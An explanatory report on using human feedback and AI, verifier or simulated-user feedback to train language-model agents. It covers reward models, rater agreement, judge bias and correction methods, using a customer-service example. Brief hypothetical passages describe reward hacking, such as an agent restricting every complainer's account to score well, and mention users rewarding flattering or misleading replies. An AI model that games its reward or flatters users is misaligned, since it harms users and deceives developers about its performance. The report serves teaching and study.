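# Human feedback and entity feedback as training signals for AI agents

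## What human feedback and entity feedback are

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent acts, receives a score for what it did, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This training signal is called human feedback if the score is based on people's judgements, and entity feedback if the judgements come from anything else, such as a second AI model or a program that runs tests. Developers of language models, the text-generating systems behind chat assistants, often use both on the same model.

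### Policy, reward and the models around them

Suppose a company builds an agent to handle customer messages. The agent sorts each message into one of three categories (refund, technical fault or abuse), then accordingly issues a refund, opens a ticket for the engineers or restricts the sender's account. A customer writes that the company has charged her twice and that the cancel button does nothing.

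The agent's policy is the trained model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For this message the policy might give "refund" a probability of 0.5, "technical fault" 0.4 and "abuse" 0.1, and the agent draws one of them. The reward is the number that training tries to make the policy earn more of. Say that "refund" earns 1 here and the other two earn 0. The expected reward on this message is then 0.5, and an adjustment that moves the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raises it to 0.7. Over all messages $x$ and actions $y$, training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward $r$:

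$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

The formula doesn't explain why "refund" should earn 1. In textbook problems, the designer specifies the reward in advance. For example, a thermostat in Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (print edition 2026) earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. There is no such measurement for customer messages. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success is hard to define formally in many applications, and that a convenient stand-in invites reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. If the company gave a point for every conversation that ended without a call to a human employee, an agent could score very well by restricting the account of everyone who complained.

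The alternative is to evaluate what the agent did. But training produces far more outputs than people can read, so developers usually collect a limited set of judgements and use them to train a reward model, which is separate from the policy and predicts scores for new outputs. The company's supervisors might compare a few thousand pairs of replies, and the reward model would score the rest.

The thermostat starts with random behaviour, but the customer agent starts as a language model that can already read and write. Careless training could ruin those abilities, so training usually subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy moves too far from the starting model, which is called the reference policy.

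The RLHF Book describes a standard set-up in which the model completes a prompt from a dataset, one score covers the whole completion, and the episode ends. Sorting a message fits this set-up, but acting on it often doesn't. If the agent asks for an order number, the customer's answer changes what the agent has to respond to next, and the harm from wrongly restricting an account may only show up several messages later.

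### The shared loop

Training on either signal repeats the same cycle:

1. The policy produces an output. It reads the complaint about the double charge and proposes a refund.
2. Someone or something judges the output. This is the step where the two signals differ: with human feedback a person does the judging, with entity feedback an AI model, a test or some other entity does.
3. The judgement becomes a reward, either directly or through a reward model.
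4. An optimisation algorithm updates the policy so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely, and the next message comes in.

How feedback is converted into a reward depends on the form of the judgement, whoever made it. A test result is already close to a number, and a supervisor's mark out of ten is one, but a supervisor's preference for one reply over another is not. Human comparisons are used to train a preference model, which then supplies the reward. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the same process with an AI model picking the better of two outputs. Interconnects' *Beyond human data*, a newsletter article about the method, likewise describes the resulting optimisation as quite similar to earlier work with human labels.

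Judgements can also be expressed in words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning from natural-language feedback, includes comments from a person, an external tool or model, or the learning model itself. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that users, tools and automated judges routinely write critiques of model outputs, but the usual reward discards that detail and keeps only one bit per attempt (pass or fail, better or worse).

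Feedback is a training signal only when developers use it to change the model's parameters. If the customer answers "I want my money, not a ticket", the agent may correct itself within the conversation, but its policy does not change. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of interaction, which leaves the parameters alone, from feedback that developers use to change them.

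### The two definitions, and some confusing names

Human feedback means judgements of an agent's output made by people, whether hired raters, experts or users. Kaufmann and colleagues list several forms it can take: comparisons, rankings, scores, corrections, advice on actions, free text and unintentional signals. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) regard comparisons of two outputs as a very limited way for a person to communicate, and observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that they have become so common that many people treat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a synonym for them. In the running example, a supervisor who chooses between two replies gives explicit feedback. A customer who abandons the chat halfway through gives implicit feedback, which is much harder to interpret. An employee who writes out the ideal reply demonstrates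 good behaviour instead of judging the agent's.

Entity feedback, which is not a standard term, means evaluative signals from any source other than a person. The closest established term is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which covers only signals from an AI model. Interconnects once proposed the broader term "reinforcement learning from computational feedback" to cover any computed measure of success, such as unit tests for code.

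The obvious abbreviation for reinforcement learning from entity feedback, RLEF, already has other meanings. Wang and colleagues use it for environment feedback, such as a shopping simulator's score for the product that an agent bought. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, use it for execution feedback, meaning the results of running code that a model has written, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses it that way. The word "entity" can also cause confusion, because Wang and colleagues write that rewards come from "external entities" and count humans among them.

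### The kinds of entity

Four kinds of entity are common in this kind of training. They differ in whether they judge at all, whether they have their own aims, and whether they change as the learner changes.

| Entity | Does it judge the output? | Does it have aims of its own? | Does it change as the learner changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Yes | No, it applies criteria that others chose | Only if developers update it, or if the learner judges itself |
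| Peer agent | Usually not; its responses affect the reward | Yes | Yes, if it is learning too |
| Simulated user | Sometimes | Only those its designers wrote for it | Its replies do; the simulator stays fixed unless developers retrain it |
| Verifier | No, it checks | No | No |

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score another model's outputs. It often uses a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A set of general principles used this way is also called a constitution. The company's rubric might contain the line "do not restrict an account unless the message contains a threat". According to the RLHF Book, models of the generation of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were not reliable enough to act as judges, and the method became practical with GPT-4. The judge may also be the learner itself, or a copy of it. If the learner grades its own outputs with its current parameters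 instead of using a frozen copy, the judge changes at every update.

A peer agent is another agent in the same task whose responses affect the learner's reward. Suppose the customer sends her own AI assistant to argue for refunds, built to recover as much money as possible. The company's agent does well or badly depending on whether the assistant accepts its offer or pushes for more, but the assistant does not grade it. If the assistant's developers keep training it, a reply from the company's agent that settled disputes in March may fail in June, even though the company has changed nothing. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that give a learner outside help, which may come from a human, a repository of data or another agent. That help is meant to get the learner to its goal sooner, whereas a peer agent may gain when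 the learner loses.

A simulated user takes a person's place in the conversation. For example, the company could instruct a language model to play a customer who has paid twice, wants the money back and gives up after three questions. The simulated customer acts as a judge if it rates the service at the end, but it might only react, while a separate check decides whether the refund went through. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning loop in which a language model, besides serving as the policy, can determine what happens next or compute the reward. A simulated user that only reacts determines what happens next, while an AI judge computes the reward.

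Some writers use the term more loosely. Wang and colleagues call the reward model of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, a user simulator because it predicts how people would score a reply. The reward model never takes a turn in the conversation, so it is not a simulated user as this report uses the term.

A verifier is an automatic check that returns a result without a judgement of taste. The company might have a script that queries the payment system and confirms that the right sum reached the right card. In work by Gehring and colleagues, a model wrote a solution to a competitive programming problem, saw the results of a set of public tests, and could try again, with three attempts in all. The reward also depended on private tests, which the model never saw: it was 1 if every public and private test passed and −1 if any failed, with a small deduction for attempts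 that contained no valid code.

Their results also show that a model can read feedback without using it well until it is trained to do so. Before training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 26.2% of the test problems when it made three independent attempts and 27.4% when it could read the public test results between attempts, a gain of about one percentage point. After training with a reward for the final outcome, the figures were 30.3% and 40.1%, a gain of about ten points from the same kind of feedback.

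### A difference of degree

Human feedback and entity feedback are less distinct than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues describe AI feedback as essentially indirect human feedback, since the models that give it learned from data that people had annotated. They also note that ordinary RLHF could be called "model feedback", because a reward model produces the scores during training. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly describes a language model's environment as any external evaluator, most often a model that imitates human evaluations.

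Human feedback can reach an agent through a model, and entity feedback can depend on human decisions. If the company's supervisors compare 5,000 pairs of replies in January, the reward model may score half a million replies in February that no supervisor reads. An AI judge learned from text that people wrote, and usually from earlier human ratings too, and it applies a rubric that somebody at the company drafted. In Anthropic's method, people wrote the principles, although they supplied no labels for harmful outputs. Even with the payment script, a person decided what the right sum is.

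Rewards vary in how directly they reflect a person's judgement. A supervisor may have judged the reply being rewarded, similar replies, or only the general rule. One workable way to distinguish human feedback from entity feedback is by who made the judgements. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons transmits human feedback, while an otherwise identical model fitted to an AI judge's comparisons transmits entity feedback, even though the policy receives the same sort of number from either.

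### From human trainers to AI feedback

People rewarded simple agents by hand well before language models worked well. Kaufmann and colleagues trace direct human reward back to work from 2001 and to TAMER, a method from 2008–2009 in which a person watched an agent and scored its actions. A later method, COACH, treated the same scores as judgments of whether an action was better than what the agent currently tended to do. On that interpretation, a trainer's praise depends on the agent's current behaviour and may stop once good behaviour is routine. In 2011 two groups independently introduced learning from preferences, where a person says which of two behaviours is better without scoring either. Most people now cite 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the start of RLHF. They trained agents on Atari games from human choices between short clips of play. They called it preference-based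 learning, and the name RLHF caught on some years later.

The RLHF Book dates the move to language models to 2019. InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. Its training began with human-written examples, continued with a reward model built from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and ended with reinforcement learning on about 31,000 more. OpenAI said that ChatGPT used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. In December 2022, Anthropic published its work on AI feedback and gave RLAIF its name. Automatic checks later became a major source of reward. The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from late 2024, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, finished its training on a mixture of verifiable rewards and preference reward models. The RLHF Book reports that academic studies find AI-generated preference data about as good as human data, but that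 the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

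## Choosing who gives the feedback

Before collecting any feedback, a developer has to decide who or what will provide it. The source can differ between parts of the same agent. The company in the running example could check refunds with its payment script, let an AI judge compare the wording of replies, and ask supervisors whether a customer deserved to lose access to her account.

### What the choice depends on

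It makes sense to first ask whether a program can check the output. If one can, a verifier is usually cheap to run and consistent. But no script can establish whether a reply was polite or whether an angry message was a threat, so for much of the agent's work the company has to choose between people and an AI judge.

The most obvious difference is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that labelling a comparison of two short summaries costs about $0.06 with an AI and about $0.67 with a human. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and covers two readings of each pair, each with about 830 tokens (word fragments) of input and 61 of output. The human figure uses Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words for 304 words of text. Neither figure includes setting up the labelling, training the raters or hiring experts. At these prices, 5,000 comparisons would cost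 the company about $3,350 with human raters and $300 with an AI judge.

An AI judge is also fast enough to score every new output during training, which human raters are too slow to do. This can avoid relying on a reward model, which usually learns from outputs of the starting policy and so gives less reliable scores as training changes what the policy writes.

Expertise can outweigh both. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased model could do serious harm. Confidentiality may also limit who can judge. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLTHF* that a firm that fine-tunes models for customers may not be allowed to see all their data, which leaves only the customers' own specialists. Models can still help people judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports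 significant gains when raters were given critiques written by a model, even on summaries they could assess fairly easily without help.

It is hard to get feedback that is both consistent and representative of different people's values. Two supervisors may disagree about a reply because one of them misread it, or because they want different things from customer service. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), presents AI feedback partly as a remedy for this subjectivity. Using one AI judge with a single rubric removes disagreement caused by careless reading, but it also removes disagreement that shows what different people value. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* offers a partial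 solution, in which several AI judges apply different rubrics and a trained system combines their outputs to predict what different personas would prefer. A persona is only a description of a type of person, so the company would still have to ask some real customers whether the descriptions fit.

### A direct comparison of the two signals

In work first released in 2023, Lee and colleagues trained the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, separately on human feedback and AI feedback. It was the smallest Google model in the experiment. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful dialogue replies, and giving harmless dialogue replies. For each task, the researchers took a set of comparisons that people had already labelled and had the much larger PaLM 2 L label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a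 policy. Finally, three human evaluators ranked the outputs for each item, with no right answer to check them against.

Evaluators may prefer a summary just because it is longer, and both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore also estimated what the win rates would be if the summaries were equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
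|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The two signals did about equally well on both tasks, and the unadjusted differences between them were not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged 88% of replies harmless with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. This measure doesn't show whether the harmless replies were also useful.

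Reward models trained on AI feedback predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human feedback, with 74.2% accuracy against 79.3% on summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful dialogue. The policies trained with the two kinds of reward model still performed equally well. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may be a poor guide to its usefulness in training, and that the real test is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

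Combining human and AI labels did not improve results on summaries. A policy whose reward model was trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that other combinations might work better, such as training on AI feedback first and refining with human feedback, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

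These results are a weak basis for choosing feedback for an agent today. The models date from 2023, and both the judges and the outputs they assess have changed a lot since. Each task ended after one summary or one reply, so the experiment didn't cover longer exchanges like the customer agent's. The evaluators were people giving their impressions, so an error that people tend to miss wouldn't have counted against either policy. The comparison also used the same number of labelled pairs for both signals. A developer with a fixed budget could buy about eleven AI labels for the price of one human label, and the experiment doesn't show how much the extra ten would help.

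### Does the gain come from the feedback or from a stronger model?

A model trained on AI feedback may improve because comparisons teach it well, or because the critic is a better model than the one that wrote its earlier training examples. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate these explanations. In the usual recipe, a model first imitates answers written by a teacher, then learns from a critic's preferences. Open-source developers often used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic.

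One study kept the prompts the same and varied the teacher, the model whose responses other models imitated. When models imitated GPT-3.5 on a tenth of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest, most gained more than ten percentage points over models that only imitated GPT-3.5. But models that only imitated GPT-4 did as well as the models trained on its preferences, or better. When GPT-4 provided both the responses to imitate and the preferences, its feedback added little or nothing to the gains from imitation. The same pattern appeared when Claude replaced GPT-4.

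A simplified problem with 100 possible answers suggests why. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. The student improved when it learned from 500,000 pairs of its own answers labelled by the critic. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers gave a higher average reward, because feedback can only reinforce answers that appear among the candidates, and the student's pairs contained almost no very good ones.

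The learner matters too, and changing it affected win rates much more than changing the training data did. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model after training on preferences between its own answers, and 47.6% after training on preferences between Mistral 7B's answers. Mistral won 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's.

GPT-4 was both the critic and the evaluator, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences. But it was also grading models that had learned to write like it, and it may have scored them higher for the resemblance. Human evaluators might have found a smaller advantage for imitation.

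Lee and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. Evaluators preferred the trained models' summaries to the original human-written ones about 80% of the time, so the demonstrations were indeed weak. But in helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues also used the same model as both the judge and the starting policy, and the trained policy still beat the baseline 66% of the time. Feedback must therefore be able to improve a policy even when no stronger model is involved.

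If a strong model can already write good answers, it makes sense to try imitating them first. This may also cost less than AI feedback, because an AI judge has to read two full answers to compare them, while a teacher only has to write one. People, by contrast, find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an excellent one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is why human feedback improves on human demonstrations, since raters recognise and reward detailed answers that they would not have taken the trouble to write.

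### Noisy people and biased judges

A common rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Noisy errors vary from one judgement to the next, so they tend to cancel out, while biased errors go the same way each time and accumulate.

Suppose each of the company's supervisors picks the right category for a message 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The company can ask three supervisors and take the majority. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

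$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

With five supervisors it is right about 90% of the time:

$$0.75^5 + 5 \times 0.75^4 \times 0.25 + 10 \times 0.75^3 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.90$$

Suppose an AI judge is also right 90% of the time, but all its errors are on one kind of message. A tenth of the messages come from customers who swear without threatening anyone. The judge always labels these messages "abuse", so asking it five times gives the same wrong answer each time.

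Both sources are now 90% accurate, but they would train very different agents. The supervisors' mistakes are scattered over all kinds of messages, while the judge consistently mislabels messages from customers who swear, so an agent trained on its labels will learn to restrict those customers' accounts. The company could avoid this even with one supervisor per message instead of five. If 1,000 customers swear, the judge will label all 1,000 messages wrong, but single supervisors will label about 750 of them right, and a reward model that sees many similar messages can learn the majority pattern.

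The rule of thumb depends on human errors being independent, and often they are not. Suppose the company's training has taught every supervisor that swearing counts as abuse. They all get that tenth of the messages wrong and are right on five-sixths of the others, so each supervisor is still right 75% of the time. A majority of five is now right only 87% of the time, and no number of supervisors can get past 90%. The evaluators in Lee and colleagues' study may have shared a similar bias, towards longer summaries. With length held equal, both policies' advantage over the baseline on summaries fell by 12 points, although three people had evaluated every item. Some of the preference for length may have been justified, since a longer summary can include more of the post.

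AI judges are also less consistent than the rule implies. Swapping the order of two summaries often changed which one PaLM 2 preferred, especially in its smaller versions. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores with rankings of the same pairs of answers and found that the two disagreed in 60% of cases, for both people and AI models. So a person or model may favor one answer when scoring and the other when choosing between them.

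Averaging doesn't necessarily help even when an AI judge's answers vary. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L write 16 explanations for each pair of summaries, with some randomness, and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% for a single explanation without randomness to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with more randomness lowering it further. Averaging removed some of the variation from the randomness, but it could not correct the judge's underlying criteria for a good summary.

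The claim that people are less biased is partly true by definition, because researchers usually measure an AI judge's bias as its systematic difference from human preferences. This measure is reasonable if the aim is to please the people who did the labelling. But if the aim is to decide correctly whether a customer made a threat, supervisors can be biased too, and the company needs another standard, such as a careful review by its legal team.

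So the rule works best as advice about where to spend money. More labels from any source help reduce the effect of noise, but the company needs labels from a source that doesn't share the bias if it wants to correct for bias.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

More recent work has looked at how to combine a few human labels with many AI labels. One approach is to let an AI model label everything and send people only the cases it probably got wrong. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, did this in four steps:

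1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, following a description of the task and some principles.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. If it scores the answer that GPT-4o chose far above the other, the label fits the general pattern. If the gap is small or negative, the label is doubtful.
3. People label a selection of the doubtful pairs. The method flips the most strongly contradicted labels without asking anyone.
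4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, which count several times over, and on the AI labels that looked safe. The process then repeats.

On Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, accuracy against human preferences rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the data. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% labelled. The human labels were essential to these gains. Without them, retraining the model on its own best guesses for five rounds raised accuracy on the dialogue data from 75.0% to only 75.7%, and did not reveal what the model had misunderstood.

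The researchers then trained policies on each set of labels and measured how often they beat the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as evaluator.

| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

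In dialogue, AI labels alone did not improve on the starting model, which is worse than Lee and colleagues' comparison would suggest. The same small amount of human labelling helped much more when it went to doubtful pairs. More surprisingly, the mixed labels beat the purely human ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the method filtering out noisy labels, including human ones. The margins are only two or three points and rest on one AI evaluator's judgments, so the result is stronger evidence that mixed labelling can replace full human labelling than that it works better.

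This kind of routing is better at catching noise than bias, because the reward model finds labels that conflict with the overall pattern, and a consistent mistake can become part of that pattern. If GPT-4o called every swearing customer abusive, the reward model could learn this mistake and give those labels a large gap, which would mark them as safe. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the safest-looking labels, but the check covers less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than five messages out of 5,000. A company using this method would be wise to have supervisors label a larger random sample as well.

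### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

With a random sample, the developer can also measure how far the AI judge is off on average and adjust for it, instead of looking for individual mistakes. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the judge reads 10,000 messages and decides that 30% of them deserve a refund. Supervisors label 200 messages chosen at random. On those 200, the judge says 33% deserve a refund and the supervisors say 26%, so the judge is seven points too generous. The corrected estimate for all the messages is 30 − 7 = 23%. In general:

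$$\text{corrected} = \text{AI}_{\text{all}} + a\,(\text{human}_{\text{sample}} - \text{AI}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $a$ sets how much of the correction to apply, and is 1 in the example. In training, the same calculation applies to each update of the model's parameters rather than to a percentage.

A full correction removes the bias on average, but the correction itself comes from only 200 messages and may be well off by chance. Labelling another million messages with the AI judge would not make it more precise. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that corrections of this kind have a minimum error that depends on the number of human labels, except in special cases. They therefore allow a partial correction. With a very large supply of AI labels, the best value of $a$ is

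$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S$ is the part of the randomness in human labels that the AI labels cannot predict. Take $B^2 = 0.01$ and $S = 1$. With 100 human labels, $a^*$ is 0.5, so the method applies half the correction. The expected squared error is then 0.005, compared with 0.01 for either no correction or a full one. With 900 human labels, $a^*$ rises to 0.9, because the measured correction has become more trustworthy. A developer doesn't know $B$ or $S$ in advance, so the method adjusts the strength of the correction during training.

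Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier correction methods when human labels are scarce, but they trained only small models, the largest being Llama-3.2-3B. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also treats AI preferences as biased observations of human ones and uses human labels to correct them. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that image generators trained on corrected AI labels match or beat those trained on human labels alone, and clearly beat those trained on uncorrected AI labels.

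Routing and correction need different samples. The simple correction assumes that the messages people label are typical of the rest. If supervisors see only the doubtful ones, the judge will look much worse than it is, and the correction will be too large. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which applies the technique to ranking models, notes that most such methods assume that selection doesn't depend on earlier answers, though some newer ones relax this. The company's simplest solution is to split its human budget between doubtful cases and a random sample.

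### Matching the source to the situation

The table below gives a reasonable starting point for each situation. Most agents will need more than one row.

| Situation | Source of feedback | Reason or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result, such as whether the right refund arrived | Verifier | People still have to define the right result |
| A strong model can already write good answers | Imitation of those answers first, then an AI judge if it adds anything | Much of the apparent gain from feedback may come from the stronger model |
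| There are many short outputs and the criteria are familiar | AI judge | People should label a random sample to reveal bias |
| The AI judge is mostly right but makes scattered mistakes | AI judge, with people on doubtful cases | A consistent mistake may not look doubtful |
| The AI judge leans in a known direction | AI labels corrected with a random human sample | The number of human labels limits the precision |
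| Mistakes could seriously harm someone, as in medicine, law or employment | Trained experts | Several experts help only if they don't share the same error |
| People reasonably want different things | Raters from each affected group | A single average would hide the disagreement |
| Outputs are hard for people to assess unaided | People with AI-written critiques | The people still make the judgement |
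| Success depends on how someone responds over several turns | Simulated user or peer agent, with a check on the outcome | Real users may respond differently |

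## Collecting human judgements and turning them into a reward

Suppose the company in the running example wants a reward based on its supervisors' judgement of how well a reply treats a customer. It has to choose the supervisors, tell them what to look for, show them replies, record their answers and fit a reward model to the results. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, calls this the most opaque part of how developers now train models after their initial training. Two older OpenAI papers describe it in unusual detail. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) produced InstructGPT. The models are long out of date, but the procedure is still recognisable.

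### Choosing the raters

InstructGPT's developers hired about 40 contractors after testing how well applicants recognised harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. The summarisation researchers put new raters through a paid training round and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Hired raters can apply one standard to thousands of items, but they are judging answers to other people's requests, and InstructGPT's raters could only guess what the person who wrote each request had wanted.

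Judging some outputs also requires specialist knowledge. InstructGPT's raters usually skipped these outputs, which left the reward model with little to learn from on difficult subjects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from NVIDIA, used specialists in science, programming and languages other than English for about 54% of its samples.

Ordinary users know what they wanted, so a product can ask them to judge its replies. It can show them two replies and ask which is better, as ChatGPT has done, or offer a thumbs-up button. But only some users respond, and they may be unusually pleased or angry. Users may also reward an agent for flattering or misleading them, a problem covered later in the report.

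Users also give implicit feedback through clicks and exits. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a way to learn what these signals mean. Researchers first give people a known goal and observe how they react as an agent helps or hinders them. The company could pay people to pursue a refund and record how their behaviour differs when they fail to get one.

### Writing the instructions

Kaufmann and colleagues describe an early language-model project in which researchers and hired raters picked the best of four outputs. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Chance agreement would be 25%. The trained model's summaries looked good to the raters but fairly poor to the researchers.

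The summarisation researchers tried to avoid this by doing many comparisons themselves before writing any instructions. They hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and then drafted guidance for everyone else. The guidance listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to style. Raters also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, because ambiguities are harder to notice once you know what the writer meant.

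Instructions to raters can affect the model in unexpected ways. InstructGPT's developers told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and suspected this was why the model hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

Sometimes it is better to give no standard. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) gave participants no definition of a good reply because they wanted to find out what different people value. The company might give its supervisors strict rules about when a refund is due but leave them free to judge tone.

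### Choosing which outputs to show

The summarisation researchers collected new comparisons as the policy changed, to keep the reward model reliable. The summaries came from the starting model, the current policy, several baselines and the original human authors.

Agreement between raters and researchers also depends on the difficulty of the pairs. It ranged from about 65%, for the weakest raters on two summaries from the same trained policy, to about 85%, for the best raters on the easiest pairs. Easy pairs give cleaner labels but teach the reward model less about the close choices that a good policy has to make. Differences in length can also distract raters, so Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to limit its replies to 50 words.

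Showing raters several outputs at once saves time because they only have to read the request once. InstructGPT's developers asked raters to rank four to nine outputs per request. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the developers shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched the training data too closely to do well on new cases. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one request together.

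### Asking for comparisons or ratings

Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency. A rating depends on an unstated baseline, so a strict supervisor's six may mean the same as a generous colleague's eight. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps any ratings as extra information.

Ratings show how much better one reply is than another, and researchers can convert them into comparisons but not the other way round. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. They accept that the slider takes more thought, adds noise and makes answers harder to compare between people.

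Raters can also grade a comparison instead of only picking the better response. The summarisation raters used a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better. Some scales allow a tie, while the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude forced a choice. Forcing a choice produces a label for every pair, but the label may be nearly random if the replies are almost identical.

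Grades can also depend on who trained the raters. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from one vendor more often called a response "better" or "much better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". The dataset's developers suspect that the first vendor had encouraged strong judgements. Even one rater's standard can shift, because fatigue and earlier items affect later answers. Shuffling items and keeping sessions short should help.

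### Measuring agreement

The two OpenAI projects measured how often two people chose the same output. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Project | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 72% |
| | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Raters who supplied training data | 72.6% |
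| | Separate raters who took no screening test | 77.3% |

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each person independently finds it with probability $p$. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement of 72% means

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72, \qquad p \approx 0.83$$

The majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time, and would agree about 78% of the time with a researcher as accurate as a single rater. When the summarisation researchers took the most common label from three raters, agreement with their own choices rose from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

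Agreement rates cannot show whether raters made mistakes or had different preferences. Random mistakes could explain these numbers, but they would be the same if nobody made a mistake and 83% of people preferred one summary while 17% preferred the other.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish them by reading the disputed cases. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which only combined labels had previously been published. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

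Most disagreements between raters came from taste or unclear requests. Differing preferences about the amount of detail contributed to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. A dispute could have several causes. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, but these results make it hard to dismiss dissenting raters as careless.

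### Fitting the reward model

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a reply offering a refund scores 2 and a reply opening a ticket scores 1, the model predicts that a supervisor will prefer the refund with probability $1/(1+e^{-(2-1)}) \approx 0.73$.

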